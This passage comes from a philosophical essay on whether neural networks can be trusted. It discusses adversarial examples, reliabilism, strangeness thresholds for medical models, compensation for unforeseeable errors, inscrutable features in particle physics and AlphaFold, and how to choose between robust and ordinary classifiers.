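Now suppose the patient's case looks clear, and the doctor gets only one in 1,000 such cases wrong. If the model still gets 1% of them wrong, the doctor is right in about 91% of their disagreements. Experts usually make fewer mistakes on easy cases, but a model that makes strange errors may not. So the doctor can be the better guide for this patient despite a worse overall score. Error rates are enough to show this, as long as they are measured on similar cases.

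Grote and colleagues also discuss Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process needs to be reliable only in situations similar to the actual one. Whether a network meets this standard depends greatly on what counts as similar. An adversarial example is very close to an ordinary photograph in its pixels. But if similar situations are those that could easily have arisen, adversarial examples count only where someone is trying to fool the network, because random noise hardly ever produces them.

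Beddor favours combining reliabilism with the rival view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. This could explain why the single hippopotamus answer matters. Roger's score barely changes, but people who hear the answer have new evidence about how he reaches his judgments.

### Suspending trust without abandoning it

Durán defends reliabilism by setting out when people should suspend or revise their trust in an algorithm. One example is a face-recognition program that worked well until people began wearing masks during the pandemic. Its users should suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or the developers adapt the program, but they need not conclude that it was never reliable.

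Other failures call for more than suspension. One network identified supposed criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, but its developers had not connected facial features with any theory of crime. Durán argues that accuracy was the wrong evidence of reliability and that users should demand better evidence. A program for detecting drug abuse flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had thought to check for this, so Durán proposes that doctors and researchers debate such outputs and overrule them where necessary.

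Durán also suggests rerunning an algorithm after a bad error. If the error was a random fault, it is unlikely to recur, and people can go on trusting the algorithm. This is little help with adversarial examples, because a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same picture the same label every time. People can also suspend trust only if they notice that circumstances have changed, which is easy with masks but not with invisible changes to an image. Durán grants that these conditions probably won't cover every case, but thinks that withdrawing trust after a single serious error would require more certainty than any theory can provide.

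### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys suggested adding a second requirement to reliabilism. Scientists would turn their judgments of similarity into a measure d of how far an answer is from the truth, and agree on a threshold δ. A model g would count as reliable only if

d(g(x), correct answer for x) ≤ δ for every input x.

Suppose "cube" is at a distance of 1 from "box", 3 from "pyramid" and 9 from "hippopotamus". A threshold of 4 would let Roger mistake a cube for a pyramid but not for a hippopotamus. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider using such a threshold to decide which models hospitals may use, and raise two objections.

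They first object that nobody can be certain a model meets the limit, because the limit applies to every input and tests cover only some. If 10,000 random tests find no violations, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (again with 95% confidence). That would allow 300 violations in a million uses, and an attacker who searches for them could cause more.

Test results are a guide to future cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones, and Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that nobody can justify assuming this without circular reasoning. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they recommend the more modest goal of predicting almost as well as the best of several competing methods. This involves combining the methods' predictions and giving more weight to methods that have succeeded more often. With m methods and n predictions, the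 success rate of the combination is at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best method, whatever the future is like. With ten methods, this limit is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 100,000.

The guarantee is only as good as the best method available. If all the methods make the same strange errors, as networks that share adversarial examples do, the combination will make them too. Users of the combination also have to learn the correct answers later to update the weights.

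A strangeness limit can sometimes hold by design. If every label a model can give is within δ of every other, no input can make it break the limit. But that model could only distinguish similar things, such as different kinds of box.

The second objection is that the limit would favour less accurate models over more accurate ones that sometimes fail strangely. Adversarially trained networks, for example, usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A model that got 970 of 1,000 cases right and made no strange errors would do 30 units of harm, compared with 67 for the more accurate model. If each strange error did 5 units of harm instead of 20, the more accurate model would do only 22.

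A limit based on similarity can also allow the most harmful mistakes. The death cap looks like some edible mushrooms, so a program that confused them might stay within the limit, while one that mistook a mushroom for a hat would exceed it. A hospital that wants to prevent harm would do better to limit how harmful errors can be than how strange they can be.

### Blame for errors that nobody could foresee

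According to most philosophical accounts, people are to blame for an outcome only if they knew their actions would probably cause it or were at fault for not knowing. A pharmacist who forgets to ask about allergies, for example, is to blame for a reaction that the question would have prevented. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that strange errors cannot be blamed on this kind of neglect, because people cannot predict what the errors will be like and, without a theory of artefacts, the engineers could have done nothing to find out.

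Developers are still to blame for ordinary errors that proper testing would have revealed. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur is also responsible for taking that risk into account and telling patients, who may need to know about it to give informed consent. But blame for a particular harm can be hard to assign when one company builds a general-purpose network and another group adapts it for medicine.

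Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend compensating victims without first identifying someone to blame. Running a compensation fund would require only a rough estimate of how often harm occurs. If a strange error harms three patients in every 1,000 and each receives €10,000, a charge of €30 per patient would cover the payments.

Their claim that engineers could do nothing to anticipate strange errors seems too strong. Wang and colleagues had no theory of artefacts, but they discovered KataGo's weakness against rings by training an adversary to beat it. A company that puts a model into a hospital without a similar search has neglected an available precaution, even if the search would have missed some errors.

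### The Actually Smart Hans problem

In science, a model may succeed because of a feature that people cannot understand. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that do well on tests by relying on cues that don't work elsewhere. Boge describes a network that outscored people at a pinball video game by repeatedly nudging the table, which would probably have ended the game on a real machine.

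Boge calls the opposite situation the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network predicts very well using features that hold across large, complex data sets but that people can't easily recognise. The network then has functional concept proxies for which scientists have no matching concepts, so they cannot explain why it succeeds or use those features to build theories of their own.

A mild version of this occurs in particle physics. Baldi and colleagues trained a network on simulated particle collisions, using basic measurements such as a particle's momentum across the beam. The network improved only slightly when they added quantities that physicists calculate from these measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. It had apparently already learned to extract much of this information from the basic measurements.

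Chang and colleagues tested the idea by removing information about mass from similar data. They weighted the simulated collisions so that every mass was equally common. In one of their two models of the physics, the network then did no better than guessing. They could run this test because physicists already knew that mass might matter. If the network had relied on a quantity that nobody had thought of, they would not have known what to remove.

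### Protein folding

Buckner considers whether biologists should rely on features they do not understand to predict how proteins fold. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Scientists used to predict these shapes mainly with models of the energies and forces involved. The principles behind these models were easy to understand, but their predictions had limited accuracy. In its first appearance at the field's main prediction contest, the neural network AlphaFold beat the best such models on 40 of 43 test proteins.

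Boge reports that AlphaFold2 predicted two thirds of the test structures in 2020 to within the accuracy of laboratory measurements. He also quotes a staff member of the protein-folding project Foldit, who wrote earlier that year that the original AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

Later research suggested that such networks may detect "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread across the whole chain. Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that these are like the non-robust features in images, since they are complex, widely distributed, useful for prediction and hard for people to understand. He cites no experiment that tested whether small changes to the input could reverse the fingerprints. Biologists would want to know whether the fingerprints were artefacts of the network before using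 them to explain how proteins fold.

### When prediction is enough

When people can compare AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes with measured ones, they can use the predictions without knowing how AlphaFold makes them. Duede argues that opacity does not matter where people can verify a network's outputs independently. It matters more when scientists treat the outputs as claims about the world. For instance, a biologist designing a protein unlike any in nature may have no measured structure to compare with the prediction before deciding whether to make the protein.

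Grote and colleagues similarly argue that a hypothesis can be worth testing whatever led the network to suggest it. If a network proposes 100 drugs for laboratory tests, a bizarre suggestion wastes one test. If doctors gave the untested drugs to patients, the same suggestion could kill a patient.

People want more from science than successful prediction. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) concludes that networks produce knowledge of how to do things but generally not knowledge with a rationale, because they are opaque. In response to this kind of worry, Buckner points out that being easy for people to understand is only one of several dimensions of explanatory power.

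| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cognitive salience | How easily people can grasp the explanation |
| Precision | How exactly it specifies what it explains |
| Factual accuracy | How well it fits the facts |
| Non-sensitivity | How well it holds up when background conditions change |
| Integration | How well it fits with established theory |

Buckner thinks inscrutable features might do well enough on the other dimensions to make up for their low cognitive salience. This is most plausible for precision and less plausible for non-sensitivity, at least if the features are non-robust, since the medical networks that relied on such features did badly on blurred and noisy scans. Integration is also difficult when nobody knows what the feature is.

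Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes how an explanation relates to reality from how it relates to the people who use it. Scientists might reasonably accept an explanation that is harder to understand if it is more precise, but they have less reason to accept one based on mistaking an artefact of the network for a property of proteins, however precise its predictions.

### What to do with the features

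The competing explanations of adversarial examples suggest different ways to treat the features behind them.

| What the feature is | What to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one network | Remove it | The network loses accuracy if the feature was useful after all |
| A real pattern that people cannot see | Keep it and study it | People rely on it where the pattern no longer holds |
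| An artefact whose origin people understand | Use it within known limits | Conditions change and nobody notices |

People often have to choose a network before they know which explanation is correct, but they can still compare how well networks work under the conditions they expect. When Mouton and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean slides and the adversarially trained one on degraded slides. By their figures, the adversarially trained network is the better choice overall only if more than about 37% of the slides are degraded, or about 24% for the retinal scans.

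A laboratory that checked the quality of each slide could do better by using the ordinary network for clean slides, where the non-robust features work, and the adversarially trained one for degraded slides. But a quality check for blur and noise might miss a deliberate perturbation. If someone had a reason to tamper with the slides, such as to support a false insurance claim, the laboratory might have to use the adversarially trained network for all of them and accept more errors on clean slides.
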